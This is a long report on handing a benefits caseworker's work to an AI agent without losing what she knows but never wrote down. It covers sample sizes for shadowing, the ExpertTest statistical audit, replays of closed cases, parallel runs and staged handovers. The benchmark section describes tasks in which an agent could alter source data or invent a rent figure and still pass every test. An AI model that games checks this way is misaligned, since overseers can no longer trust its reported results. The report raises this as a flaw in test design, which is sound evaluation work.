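|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payslips missing on the fifteenth | The employer issues them late at harvest | Memory | No, the case would have closed | Unwritten fact |
| Landlord won't confirm rent | A figure from the housing officer | Phone call | No, the deadline would have passed | Relational knowledge and standing |
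| Change of address | An instruction to send nothing to the old one | The client, in confidence | No, a letter would have gone there | Withheld fact |
| Complete renewal | The client breeds canaries | Memory | Yes | Unwritten fact |

The column on whether the decision would have changed keeps the canaries from counting as much as the payslips. The observer should ask about this as soon as possible, with questions such as "How did you know that?" and "What would you have done if you hadn't known?" Kawakami and colleagues questioned screeners while they were deciding cases, but never during a call.

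At the end of each day, somebody searches the files the agent will be able to read to check whether any of the items are there. A second person then sorts a sample of the entries into the five kinds without seeing the first person's answers. If they disagree about whether the housing officer helped because of her or because of her job, they can ask him.

### How many cases to watch

Suppose a kind of case makes up a share *p* of the caseload, and the observer watches *n* cases chosen at random. The chance of missing that kind altogether is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to be no more than 0.05, so

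*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For rare cases, the answer is close to 3 divided by *p*. The last column assumes 20 working days a month, or 20 renewals a day.

| What the decision turns on | Share of renewals | Cases to watch | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that only she knows | 12% | 24 | Just over a day |
| An outside contact who will act on her word | 3% | 99 | A week |
| Something that comes up once in 400 renewals | 0.25% | 1,197 | Three months |

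A week of shadowing is therefore enough to find out that she relies on outside contacts, but one example may not show how the arrangement works. For a 95% chance of seeing at least three examples, the observer would need to watch about 210 renewals, or roughly two weeks' work. Small studies can easily miss uncommon practices. Kawakami and colleagues watched screeners take 32 calls, of which seven led to a recommendation using the tool. An observer who sees seven cases has only a 19% chance of seeing something that happens in 3% of cases.

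Not seeing a particular kind of case also doesn't prove that it never happens. Even if 100 renewals include none, there could still be nearly 12 a month.

The observer can save time by watching only the renewals most likely to depend on a contact. Suppose that 80 of the 400 renewals involve a phone call to someone other than the client, and that these include all 12 in which a contact acts on the caseworker's word. That is 15% of the 80, so the observer needs to sit in on only 19 of the renewals with these calls. It would still take about a week for 19 to come up, but the observer could do other work in between. This shortcut misses any favour the caseworker arranges in the corridor.

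These figures are about seeing a *kind* of case at least once, but an agent also needs the individual facts. If 12% of the office's 2,400 clients each have one fact that only the caseworker knows, there are 288 facts to collect. Watching 100 renewals would uncover about 12 of them. Shadowing is therefore a good way to learn what kinds of facts are missing, but going through the caseload name by name with the caseworker is a better way to collect them.

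### Where observation goes wrong

The calculation assumes that any case is equally likely to come up on any day. An observer who spends three months in the office from January will see 1,200 renewals but none of the cases that come in at harvest time. Some problems appear only when the rules change or a big employer closes. To choose when to observe, the office can check several years of records and ask the caseworker which weeks she dreads. For events that won't happen before the agent takes over, it has to rely on interviews and old cases.

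People may also work differently when someone is watching. The caseworker might follow the manual this time and close the fruit packer's case on the fifteenth, which would hide the dependence and harm him. Swinglehurst's team told staff that they wanted to learn about routines, not to judge anyone's performance, but that may not convince staff who expect an agent to replace them. A longer stay probably helps, since unusual behaviour is tiring to keep up for weeks. The office can also check its case system to see whether the caseworker held fewer cases open past the deadline than usual while the observer was there.

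Observers easily miss decisions to do nothing. If the caseworker reads a file and chooses not to send a standard warning letter because it would frighten this client, the observer only sees her close the file. Occasionally asking what she decided against can reveal these choices. The cues she has learned to recognize are just as hard to observe. An observer can note that she asked a caller whether someone else was in the room, but not what she heard in the caller's voice that made her ask.

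In the practices that Pope and colleagues studied, posters announced when observers were present, and patients as well as staff could decline to be observed. A client on the phone can't see a poster, so the caseworker would have to ask at the start of each call, and the observer would have to stop listening if the client refused. Clients with something to hide from a violent husband are probably among the most likely to refuse, so the log will contain too few withheld facts. The log will also hold sensitive material, so the observer should leave out clients' confidential reasons, and the office should keep the log where the agent can't read it until someone has decided what belongs on file.

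### What screen recordings and software logs miss

Software can cover far more cases than a human observer can. Screen recording captures what appears on the caseworker's display, and often her clicks and typing. *Process mining* reconstructs the work from software logs, which show what happened to each case and when. An analyst could run it on all 4,800 of the year's renewals, including those at harvest, and discover that the caseworker held some cases open past the fifteenth, contrary to the manual.

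For the fruit packer, the log might show a form arriving on the second, somebody opening the file on the fifteenth, and an approval on the twenty-fifth, but not the reason for the wait. A backlog would leave the same trace. A screen recording would add that she looked at the file for 40 seconds on the fifteenth and then closed it. An agent that learned from such data might conclude that it should wait ten days whenever payslips are late, which would be right for this employer but wrong for most others.

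Neither method captures what people say to each other away from the computer. At Clover, the practice that relied most on technology, a patient rang to ask for more of a painkiller that she might have been overusing. An administrator nearby overheard the clerk's side of the call and told her to check whether the patient had already got some from the out-of-hours service at the weekend. The clerk found nothing in the patient's record, and the two worked out that the service's letter had not reached the system yet. The clerk left herself a note to return to the request later that day. A log would show that she had searched the record, but not that a colleague had told her what to look for.

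Logs are most useful for choosing what to observe. If they show that staff held 30 renewals past the deadline last year, the observer can arrange to be there the next time and ask why. An office that wants candid answers should use existing logs before it installs any new recording software.

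## Testing past decisions for information missing from the file

An office can also use its closed cases to look for unrecorded knowledge, without interviewing or watching anyone. Suppose the files for two renewals look the same on the fifteenth of the month. Both clients do packing work for similar pay, neither has sent payslips, and neither answers the phone. The caseworker correctly predicts that the first client will turn out to qualify and the second won't. If she is right about many more such pairs than luck would explain, she must be relying on something the files don't contain.

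*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test based on this reasoning, called ExpertTest. For each case, the test needs what was on file when staff made the decision, what they decided or predicted, and how the case turned out. Because it uses records of past decisions, it doesn't rely on staff remembering what they know or wanting to share it.

### Pairing, swapping and counting

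The test's mathematics uses four symbols:

- *X* is the recorded information, such as the client's pay, household and employer.
- *U* is any unrecorded information the caseworker has.
- *Y* is the outcome, for example 1 if the client turns out to qualify and 0 if not.
- *Ŷ* is the caseworker's prediction of *Y*, or a decision that implies one.

The outcome and the prediction may each depend on *X*, on *U* and on chance. Nobody has to know how, and nobody has to measure *U*. The test starts from the null hypothesis that the caseworker adds nothing to the file:

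*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*

This means that *Y* and *Ŷ* are independent given *X*, so someone who already knows what is on file would learn nothing more about the outcome from her prediction. Strong evidence against this hypothesis is evidence that she uses relevant information from outside *X*.

To run the test, an analyst goes through these steps:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded information is identical or nearly so.
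2. Count the mistakes in the caseworker's predictions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two predictions but leave the outcomes where they are. Then count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, for example 1,000.
5. Work out how often the swapped data contain fewer mistakes than the real data, counting each tie as half. This share is, in effect, the p-value.

If the caseworker knows nothing beyond the file, she could just as easily have given each client in a pair the other one's prediction, so swapping the predictions should remove mistakes about as often as it adds them. If swapping nearly always adds mistakes, she was using something outside the file to tell the two clients apart.

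With yes-or-no predictions, most pairs make no difference. A swap changes the number of mistakes only in *informative* pairs, where the two predictions differ and the two outcomes also differ.

### Why comparing accuracy is the wrong test

A caseworker may know something useful even if the agent is more accurate than she is, so a manager can't rule this out by comparing their accuracy. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with an invented expert who predicts badly but has information the algorithm lacks.

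In their example, the outcome is *X* + *U* plus random noise with a variance of 1. *X* ranges from −2 to 2, and *U* from −1 to 1. The algorithm is given only *X* and uses it perfectly. The expert sees both but notices only whether each is positive or negative, and her judgment also varies at random from case to case.

The algorithm's mean squared error is 1.33, of which 1 comes from noise in the outcome and 0.33 from not knowing *U*. The expert's is 2.67, of which 1 comes from the same noise, 0.67 from her crude treatment of *X* and *U*, and 1 from her inconsistency. Even the best possible rescaling of her predictions only reduces her error to 1.92. Yet when the researchers ran ExpertTest on simulated sets of 1,000 cases, it detected her extra information 94% of the time. When they added *U* to the recorded information, leaving her with nothing extra, the test gave a false alarm only 3% of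 the time.

An agent could therefore make fewer mistakes than the caseworker and still lack information that would have improved its decisions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the corresponding point about AI systems that advise people. An AI system can become more accurate without adding any more to what an expert knows, so the useful measure is how much one party's information adds to what the other already has. In a handover, the office needs to know what the caseworker's information would add to the agent's.

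### Doctors and bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues then applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the gut. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score that helps with this decision, uses nine recorded features, including blood pressure, pulse, two blood tests and whether the patient has fainted. Guidelines say patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

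The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would have a bad outcome. A bad outcome meant urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Bad outcomes caught | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
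| Score: admit above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score: admit above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score performed at least as well as the doctors. With a threshold of 1, it caught almost as many bad outcomes and led to fewer unnecessary admissions. A hospital that looked only at this table might have chosen to admit patients based on the score alone.

ExpertTest gave a different picture. The researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine features and swapped the doctors' decisions.

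| Pairs | Swaps that add mistakes | Swaps that remove mistakes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | Below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | Below 0.001 |

The first row is small enough to check by hand. Only six of the 100 pairs are informative, so only six coin flips matter, and they have 2⁶ = 64 equally likely outcomes. The swapped data have fewer mistakes than the real data in just one outcome, when the analyst swaps only the pair the doctors got wrong. They tie in six outcomes, one where the analyst swaps none of the six pairs and five where the analyst swaps that pair and one of the other five. Counting each tie as half gives (1 + 3)/64 = 0.0625. The reported figure is 0.061 because the researchers used 1,000 random rounds of swapping instead of listing every possibility.

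Of the 1,000 pairs, 44 were informative, and the doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them, which is very unlikely to be luck. The doctors admitted nearly everyone, so they seldom treated two matching patients differently. The small number of informative pairs therefore doesn't mean that their extra knowledge was rarely useful.

The result shows that doctors used information outside the nine features, but not that this information was missing from the hospital's records. For example, blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the score doesn't include them. A doctor might learn that a patient takes them by asking, or by reading the patient's file, which an AI agent could also read.

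The admissions may also have influenced the outcomes. Patients had to be in hospital to receive urgent treatment, so if specialists treated someone who would have recovered at home, the decision to admit that patient would wrongly look correct. Alur and colleagues argue that the hospitals' procedures greatly reduce this problem. Emergency doctors decided on admission but specialists usually decided on treatment, and the researchers could see which of the patients sent home came back to the same hospital system.

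### When a language model reads the whole file

An AI agent will read much more than nine numbers. No two benefits files have the same letters, notes and scanned proofs, so an analyst can't pair identical ones. Pairing files that are only roughly similar is risky, because the caseworker may be responding to a recorded difference between them. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases with only three recorded features and an expert who had no private information. When they forced every case into a pair, the test wrongly indicated every time that the expert had private information.

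They also suggest letting *X* be the prediction of one particular model. When they paired patients by total risk score instead of by the nine separate features, the results hardly changed. A benefits office could do the same with a language model, which would read each file as it stood on the fifteenth and estimate the chance that the client will turn out to qualify. The analyst would pair clients with nearly equal estimates and test whether the caseworker's predictions still tell them apart. This measures whether her judgment adds anything to the agent's, whereas a replay compares the agent's decisions with what staff did.

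A positive result may mean that the caseworker knows something that isn't on file, or that the model overlooked something in the file. For example, if the fruit packer's old payslips carry late date stamps, a weak model might miss the pattern. To check, the office can rerun the test with a stronger model and have someone search the files in the informative pairs for the overlooked clue. If the effect disappears with the stronger model, the information was probably on file, and improving the agent would be more useful than another interview.

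The file may also reveal the caseworker's prediction. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) asked practitioners what makes a case note useful, and their answers included what the worker did and the next steps. If a note from the fourteenth reads "leave open, payslips coming", the model can copy her judgment. Her prediction then adds nothing to the file, so the test detects no unrecorded knowledge. But nobody will write such notes after she leaves. The analyst should therefore remove her notes on the renewal in question and keep those on earlier renewals, which the agent will inherit. Running the test with and without the recent notes would help show how much of what she knows normally reaches the file.

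A simpler check is to fit one model to the file alone and another to the file plus the caseworker's prediction, then compare them on new cases. Alur and colleagues mention this as a rough alternative. It doesn't produce as interpretable a p-value, but it shows how much accuracy the office would lose without her prediction.

### Cases that look alike to every model

In a follow-up, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replaced pairs of identical cases with larger groups of cases that look alike to a whole class of models. The analyst first chooses the class, such as every model the office could realistically use. A group counts as *indistinguishable* if no model in the class can predict which of its members will have which outcome. In symbols, for every model *f* in the class, the covariance within the group satisfies

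|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y*)| ≤ *α*

where *α* is a small number. The analyst then checks whether the human predictions still track the outcomes inside the group. If they do, a simple formula based on those predictions will beat every model in the class there, reducing the mean squared error by at least 4 × Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² − 2*α*.

For example, suppose half the clients in a group qualify and no model can predict which half. The best model gives everyone a 50% chance, and its error is 0.25. If the caseworker also expects half of them to qualify and is right 75% of the time, the covariance between her predictions and the outcomes is 0.125. If *α* is zero, using her predictions cuts the error by at least 0.0625, a quarter of the model's error.

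The researchers tried the method on 500 chest X-rays, which eight leading algorithms and three radiologists had checked for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well. But for 148 patients (29.6%), all eight algorithms reported a collapse. In this group, one radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients who didn't have one, while recognising 84.0% of those who did.

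The radiologists and the algorithms had both seen only the X-ray, so the radiologists' advantage did not come from information missing from the file. They were apparently better at reading some of the images. The correct answers were set by a majority vote of five other radiologists, so some of the advantage may also reflect habits that radiologists share. The study shows that people can add something to several good models at once, but such a result is not always a sign of unrecorded knowledge.

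The method also works when the human input is free text rather than a yes or no, so an office could test whether a caseworker's notes add anything to the structured fields in its database. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) uses the same approach to bring in human judgment only where it improves on every feasible model. An office might use this to decide which kinds of case should stay with the caseworker.

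*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) tries to measure how much useful information each party has. In one experiment, an AI system's predictions contained about 65% of the value that all the available information could have provided, while people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. When people could see the AI's predictions, their share rose only to 30%, so giving someone two sources of information doesn't guarantee that they will use both.

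### Screeners who saw the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare screening tool, which scores reports from 1 to 20, made it possible to test whether staff can tell apart cases that look alike on screen. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so call screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

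Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% for investigation if the true score was higher than the displayed one, but only about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened cases for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Staff had apparently recognised many of the families whose risk was understated.

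Screeners did less well when the erroneous score was too high. The highest scores triggered a flag that required a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation. Screeners sent 66% of all flagged reports for investigation, and 57% of those that should not have been flagged.

The study is weak evidence of unrecorded knowledge, because screeners could open the original government data as well as listen to the call, and some may simply have read the correct record. This suggests checking, before a handover, whether the agent will also be able to open the original data. If it receives only the faulty feed, it cannot notice that a family's history is missing.

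*Better Together*, the randomised trial in which access to a similar score reduced children's injury admissions, also suggests that staff add something to the score. Teams did not follow the score mechanically, and notes of their discussions suggest that it drew their attention to information it left out, such as changes in a family's circumstances. The researchers estimate that staff using the score did better than the score would have done alone, though they could not legally test this directly. Much of the extra information probably came from the written report of the call, which was not used in the score but which a language model could now read.

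### Decisions that change the outcome

ExpertTest assumes that the prediction does not affect the outcome, as with a weather forecast, but caseworkers' decisions often do. If the outcome is whether the fruit packer still has his benefit in December, holding his case open helps produce the result it is treated as predicting. Even a caseworker who held cases open at random would therefore seem to have knowledge that isn't in the file.

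Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted the test for this situation, using records of 3,507 meetings between advisers and 424 students at Georgia State University. Advisers logged which of 20 actions they took, such as correcting a student's timetable. For five of the actions, the test found a link to later grades or enrolment that the recorded features did not explain. Those five made up about two-thirds of the actions advisers logged.

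However, the researchers also prove that such data alone can never show that an action was expertly chosen. An adviser who picks the right students for help can produce exactly the same pattern in the data as one whose help works equally well on everyone. Students advised to make an appointment got lower grades, either because the advice did harm or, more plausibly, because advisers gave it to students who were already in trouble. Students who received a recommended timetable were more likely to enrol again, but many had asked for one because they already planned to return.

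The researchers read the advisers' comments to find out what the advisers were responding to. One adviser had chosen classrooms close together for a student who couldn't walk far. Others had acted because a student had missed appointments, had nowhere permanent to live or was in college mainly to please a parent. The reasons were so varied that adding a few fields to the database would not have captured them. But the test used only data recorded when the students enrolled, so an adviser who reacted to last term's poor grades would also have appeared to have private knowledge, even though those grades were on record.

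One way to reduce the problem is to test forecasts instead of decisions. German job centres asked caseworkers to record, usually at the first meeting, whether they expected a newly unemployed person to find work within six months. *Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) compared these forecasts for 1,158 people with those of a machine-learning model trained on detailed employment records, and with the jobseekers' own estimates. The caseworkers' forecasts sometimes contained information the model lacked, though to a lesser extent than the jobseekers' estimates did, according to the abstract of another version of the paper. An agent might therefore recover some of the missing information by asking the client. It shouldn't take the answers at face value, though, because 48% of the jobseekers said they were certain to find work.

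### Outcomes that nobody sees

Sometimes the decision also determines whether anyone learns the outcome, which statisticians call the *selective labels* problem. If the caseworker closes a case and the client never complains, the office doesn't find out whether that client still qualified. Counting every closed case as a correct closure would make her look better informed than she is and make a prejudice look like knowledge. Leaving out the closed cases doesn't help either, because all the remaining cases would have the same decision and swapping decisions would change nothing.

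The office can check a random sample of closed cases against wage records, or ask those clients for the missing proofs afterwards. It can also run a small trial for three months that include the harvest, giving every client with missing payslips ten extra days, whatever the caseworker expects. On the fifteenth, she writes down which of them she thinks will turn out to qualify. Because all of them get the extra time, the office sees many more of the outcomes.

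Suppose this produces 40 closely matched pairs, of which 12 are informative, and the caseworker was right in ten of those. The 12 coins can land in 4,096 ways. Thirteen of these give fewer mistakes than the real data and 66 give ties. Counting each tie as half, the p-value is (13 + 33) / 4,096, or 0.011. This would be good evidence that she knows something the files lack. If she expects to lose her job, though, she may get some predictions wrong on purpose, a problem that doesn't affect decisions made before anyone planned a handover.

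### How many cases the test needs

A small office may have too few informative pairs for the test to detect expertise. In simulations by Alur and colleagues where every pair was informative, 25 pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting an expert who was right on three-quarters of them. Detecting one who was right on 60% took 150 pairs. At the hospitals, only 44 in 1,000 pairs were informative. At that rate, an analyst would need about 570 closely matched pairs to get 25 informative ones.

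Knowledge that is rarely needed is especially easy to miss. If an outside contact matters in 3% of renewals, few pairs will include one of those cases, and fewer still will be informative. Schechtman and colleagues had the same difficulty with actions that advisers seldom took. Pooling several caseworkers' decisions provides more cases but won't show which of them has the knowledge. A test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the file is complete, particularly in a small office.

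### Knowledge that predicts nothing

A positive result can help an interviewer choose which cases to ask about, though it doesn't identify the missing fact or show how much harm its loss would do. The analyst can give the interviewer the informative pairs the caseworker got right, and the interviewer can put the two files in each pair side by side and ask the caseworker what made the difference.

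The test also misses knowledge that leads staff to treat every client the same way. If the whole office ignores the manual and accepts photographs of tenancy agreements, that practice doesn't cause any two clients to get different decisions, so there is nothing to swap.

Much of a liaison officer's work is getting patients home, not predicting which ones will go. For example, she might persuade the council to arrange home care late on a Friday. If she does this for every patient who needs it, her decisions don't vary, and an analyst could run ExpertTest on years of discharge records without finding any sign that the ward depends on her.

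## Testing the agent on closed cases and in live pilots

ExpertTest uses only decisions that staff have already made, so an office can run it before it has an agent. Once the office has an agent, it can test the agent on real cases to see where it makes mistakes. The safest order is closed cases first, then live cases on which the agent takes no action, then a few caseloads for which it is responsible. Stanford Law School describes a similar plan for an AI agent that would interview people seeking legal aid with housing problems, with trials on sample data, then tests with staff, then a limited pilot. This takes more work than looking up a published score, but published scores give almost no information about what is missing from an office's files.

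### What published benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing AI models. Barres and colleagues examined how many of them include organisational difficulty. In their example of establishing service dates after a merger, that difficulty includes knowing what is confidential and whom to ask first when a deadline is near.

The researchers checked the papers behind 522 prominent benchmarks for six conditions: dependence on other people's work, information that is scattered or contradictory, limits on who may decide, deadlines and waiting, conflicting interests, and circumstances that change during the task. They collected the benchmarks from two public indices, leading conferences and AI companies' reports on their own models. Claude Opus 5.5 read each paper and recorded whether it mentioned each condition, claimed to include it in the test, or reported a separate result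 for it. The model had to support every positive answer with an exact quotation, and the researchers discarded answers whose quotation was not in the paper. When they repeated the coding for 40 benchmarks, 94% of the answers about whether a paper claimed to include a condition matched.

| What the benchmark claims to include | Benchmarks out of 522 |
|---|---|
| Any of the six conditions | 118 (23%) |
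| Scattered, contradictory or tacit information | 66 (13%) |
| Knowledge that colleagues hold | 4 |
| Tacit knowledge | 2 |

Two well-known benchmarks built from real professional work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, include none of the six conditions, because the agent works alone with materials supplied at the start. The coding may have missed some conditions, since it relied on papers and not on the tasks themselves. Coverage is also improving, as 33% of the benchmarks published in 2026 are described as including at least one condition, compared with one of the 49 published before 2023. But an office could still learn nothing about its own housing officer's work from a benchmark that included all six.

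Benchmarks may also grade only part of the work. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, checked the 25 public integration tasks in APEX-SWE, a software benchmark. In 13 of them, an agent could alter the source data and still pass every test. One task requires the agent to upload a list of users. Six tests check, among other things, whether the program runs and writes a file to the right place, but none compares the uploaded list with the original. An office would make the same mistake if it checked only whether the agent approved the right renewal, because the agent could have invented the rent figure. The office should also check the amount, the evidence and the letter to the client.

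### Replaying closed cases

In a *replay*, the office gives the agent closed cases, with only what was on file at the time, and compares the agent's decisions with what staff did.

Restoring the old files is probably the hardest part. Case systems often overwrite an address or a status, so somebody has to reconstruct the earlier version from backups or a change log. Documents should count from the day the office received them, not the date printed on them. As with ExpertTest, the caseworker's notes on the renewal in question have to be removed, but her notes on earlier renewals can stay. The agent also can't have access to live systems, where it could see that the client renewed again six months later and work out that the case stayed open.

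A test that uses only the file from the day of the final decision can miss the caseworker's unrecorded knowledge. The caseworker approved the fruit packer's renewal on the twenty-fifth, when his payslips were on file, and an agent given the file as it stood that day will approve it too. The two differ only on the fifteenth, when she left the case open although the manual required her to close it. The system may not have recorded that as a decision. The office should therefore freeze each file at every deadline, as well as on the day of the final decision.

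In a replay of a closed case, the agent may ask a question that nobody can answer. The office should record the question as a separate result instead of marking it right or wrong.

After the replay, a reviewer and the caseworker go through the cases where the agent's decision differed from hers. For each case, she looks at the frozen file, not the current one, and answers one question: "What did you know that was not here?"

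| Her answer | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "That employer is always late at harvest." | An unwritten fact | Check it and put it on file |
| "It's in the letter from his last appeal." | The agent overlooked something on file | Improve the agent's search or instructions |
| "I rang the housing officer." | The case depended on a contact, and perhaps on her standing | Ask the officer what he would do for the agent |
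| "I should have closed that one." | Her own mistake | Count the agent's decision as correct |

Reviewing only the disagreements will miss some cases that depend on unrecorded knowledge. In the invented caseload, if each decision is yes or no and the caseworker's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, the two will disagree on about 41 of the month's 400 renewals. Those include 28 of the 60 that depend on something outside the file. The caseworker and the agent will agree on the other 32, often because the agent was lucky. The office should therefore also ask the caseworker about a random sample of agreements, especially where the agent gave a different reason from hers.

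Once the new facts are on file, the office needs to run the replay again with different cases, because using the same ones would show only that the agent can read the answers it has just received.

### Giving the same files to an outsider

A wrong decision in a replay can come from a gap in the file or from a poor reading of it. A *records-only trial* helps distinguish the two. An experienced caseworker from another office decides the same frozen cases from the file alone, without ringing anyone. She knows the rules and has learned on the job what to look for, but she has never met these clients or their employers.

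| | Outsider right | Outsider wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent right** | The file was probably enough | The outsider overlooked something, or the agent was lucky |
| **Agent wrong** | A better agent could probably have decided the case | The file probably lacks something |

Suppose the agent gets 35 of the month's renewals wrong. The office mixes them with 35 that the agent got right, and the outsider decides all 70 without knowing which ones the agent got wrong. If she gets ten of the 35 failures right, the office should improve the agent's handling of those ten and interview the incumbent about the other 25. This trial also comes closest to the definition of dependence, because one skilled caseworker replaces another and the main difference between them is local knowledge.

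Skilled people make mistakes with complete information too. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits difficult multiple-choice questions about food aid, each with the relevant facts about an imaginary client. The 31 caseworkers who had no help answered 49% correctly. An office should therefore let the outsider use the manual, and include some cases whose files are known to be complete. If she gets a tenth of those wrong, some of her mistakes on the other cases probably aren't caused by missing information either.

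The outsider should also write down what she would have liked to know. If she writes "Is this employer usually late?" beside the fruit packer's case, the office has found a question the agent should ask. If she holds the case open because she has seen other seasonal employers pay late, the case needed only general experience, which a line in the agent's instructions might supply.

### Running the agent beside the incumbent

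In a *parallel run*, the agent works on live cases but takes no action, while the current caseworker makes the decisions. Nobody has to reconstruct old files, and if the two disagree, the office can ask the caseworker about it the same afternoon, before she forgets her reasons.

The agent should record its decision before the caseworker makes hers, and she should not see it until she has finished. Otherwise she may copy the agent's mistakes, and the office would count them as agreement. In the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, 31 caseworkers worked alone and another 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each of 45 questions. The researchers varied how often the suggestions were right, from 53% for some caseworkers to 100% for others. On average, the suggestions raised accuracy from 49% to 70%, but on the easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds.

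People also reject good advice. On the hardest questions, caseworkers given only correct suggestions still got just 65% right, compared with 22% for those without help. An office that plans to have staff check an agent's work should expect them to miss some errors and overrule some correct decisions.

A parallel run tends to make the agent look more capable than it is, because the agent reads a file that the caseworker is still adding to. Suppose she calls a client on the twelfth to remind him about his payslips, and they arrive on the fourteenth. The agent then approves the renewal and appears not to have needed her help. To correct for this, the office can mark every item that reached the file because of something she did, and have the agent decide again from a copy without those items. This still doesn't show how clients or the housing officer would respond to the agent, because it has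 sent no messages.

### Handing over caseloads by lot

A *staged handover* makes the agent responsible for some caseloads first while the others stay as they are. The office should choose the first caseloads at random, because managers may well pick a willing team with tidy files. It should also assign whole teams or caseloads rather than single cases, because a caseworker who shares a caseload with the agent will almost inevitably help it. For example, an office with 12 caseloads could randomly assign six to the agent and compare how results change in the two groups over six months.

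The drawback is that cases within a caseload resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated cases. If a caseload has *m* cases and the correlation between results within it is *ρ*, the *m* cases are worth about

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

unrelated ones. With 400 renewals and a correlation of only 0.01, a month's caseload is worth about 80. Adding caseloads therefore helps more than adding cases to the same few.

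*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports something close to such a comparison in a large county in the western United States. Child-protection teams there decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From December 2021, the morning teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20, but a technical limitation kept the other teams from seeing it. The data covered nearly 130,000 observations from October 2020 to September 2023, with each child in each report counted separately.

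With the score available, teams accepted fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the accepted ones for a less intrusive assessment. The effects were small and mostly faded after the early months, so a three-month pilot would have made the score look more effective to the county than it turned out to be. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that established routines and workers' discretion limited its influence.

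The evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of observations. Morning teams accepted 48% of reports after the launch and afternoon teams 37%, but the researchers lacked reliable labels for morning and afternoon sessions before the launch, so they could not check directly how much the two already differed. Reports were also not randomly assigned to sessions. The tool produced a statistical score that staff could ignore, and the score did not account for what the person reporting the abuse had described. The effect of an agent that decides cases itself might not fade in the same way, but the people around it could still change their behaviour as the novelty wears off.

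### Help that disappears after the pilot

Help from an incumbent who still works nearby is often the main reason a pilot misleads. She sees that the agent is about to close the fruit packer's case and adds a note about the harvest. A client calls her because he still has her number, and she passes on what he said. When the council doesn't answer the agent's email, she calls the housing officer. She may do this out of concern for her clients, without thinking of it as part of the test. The agent's results then look good, and managers conclude they can move her elsewhere.

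Nava's tests in Riverside County show how much an agent's results can depend on the people around it. *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (Route Fifty, 2026) reports that about a dozen staff were using Nava's form-filling agent in the second phase of the pilot. *Nava Labs Demo Day* (Nava PBC, 2026) reports that by August, caseworkers had used it on applications with real families. They still completed and checked each form themselves. This setup suits a tool that will always have a caseworker beside it, and Nava PBC thinks agents are best used to assist people, not to replace them. But the finished forms can't show what the agent would have submitted alone.

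Some offices may lose that help sooner than they plan. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports the view of an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP.

To find out how much help the agent receives, the office should log it. Nava counts how often caseworkers press the buttons that stop its agent or take control from it. An office agent needs a broader log, because much of the help never passes through a button:

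- answers to the agent's questions
- notes and documents that staff add to its cases
- phone calls that staff make about its cases
- decisions that staff change or stop
- clients who contact their old caseworker instead of the agent.

The case system can list many of the edits automatically, and a short daily form can cover the calls and conversations. Each entry should record the reason for the help and whether the decision would have been different without it.

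The office then withdraws the help in steps. For the first two months, staff assist the agent freely and log what they do. For the next month, they may answer only questions that the agent asks in writing. After that, the incumbent works on another caseload for several randomly chosen weeks, and nobody who knows her clients replaces her. In the invented caseload, the same agent might make about 10 wrong decisions a month while she is nearby and 35 after she moves.

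Clients should not lose benefits because of this measurement. The agent can record its decision, and a supervisor can review every closure before the letter goes out. If the supervisor stops a wrong closure, the office still counts it as the agent's mistake. Testing the housing officer's response requires the agent to send him a real message, but it can do so early enough for somebody to ring him if he doesn't answer.

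Staff may write down everything they know as soon as they hear that the help will stop. The test is still valid because notes on file will remain after the staff leave, so only their unwritten help needs to stop.

### Easy cases and rare ones

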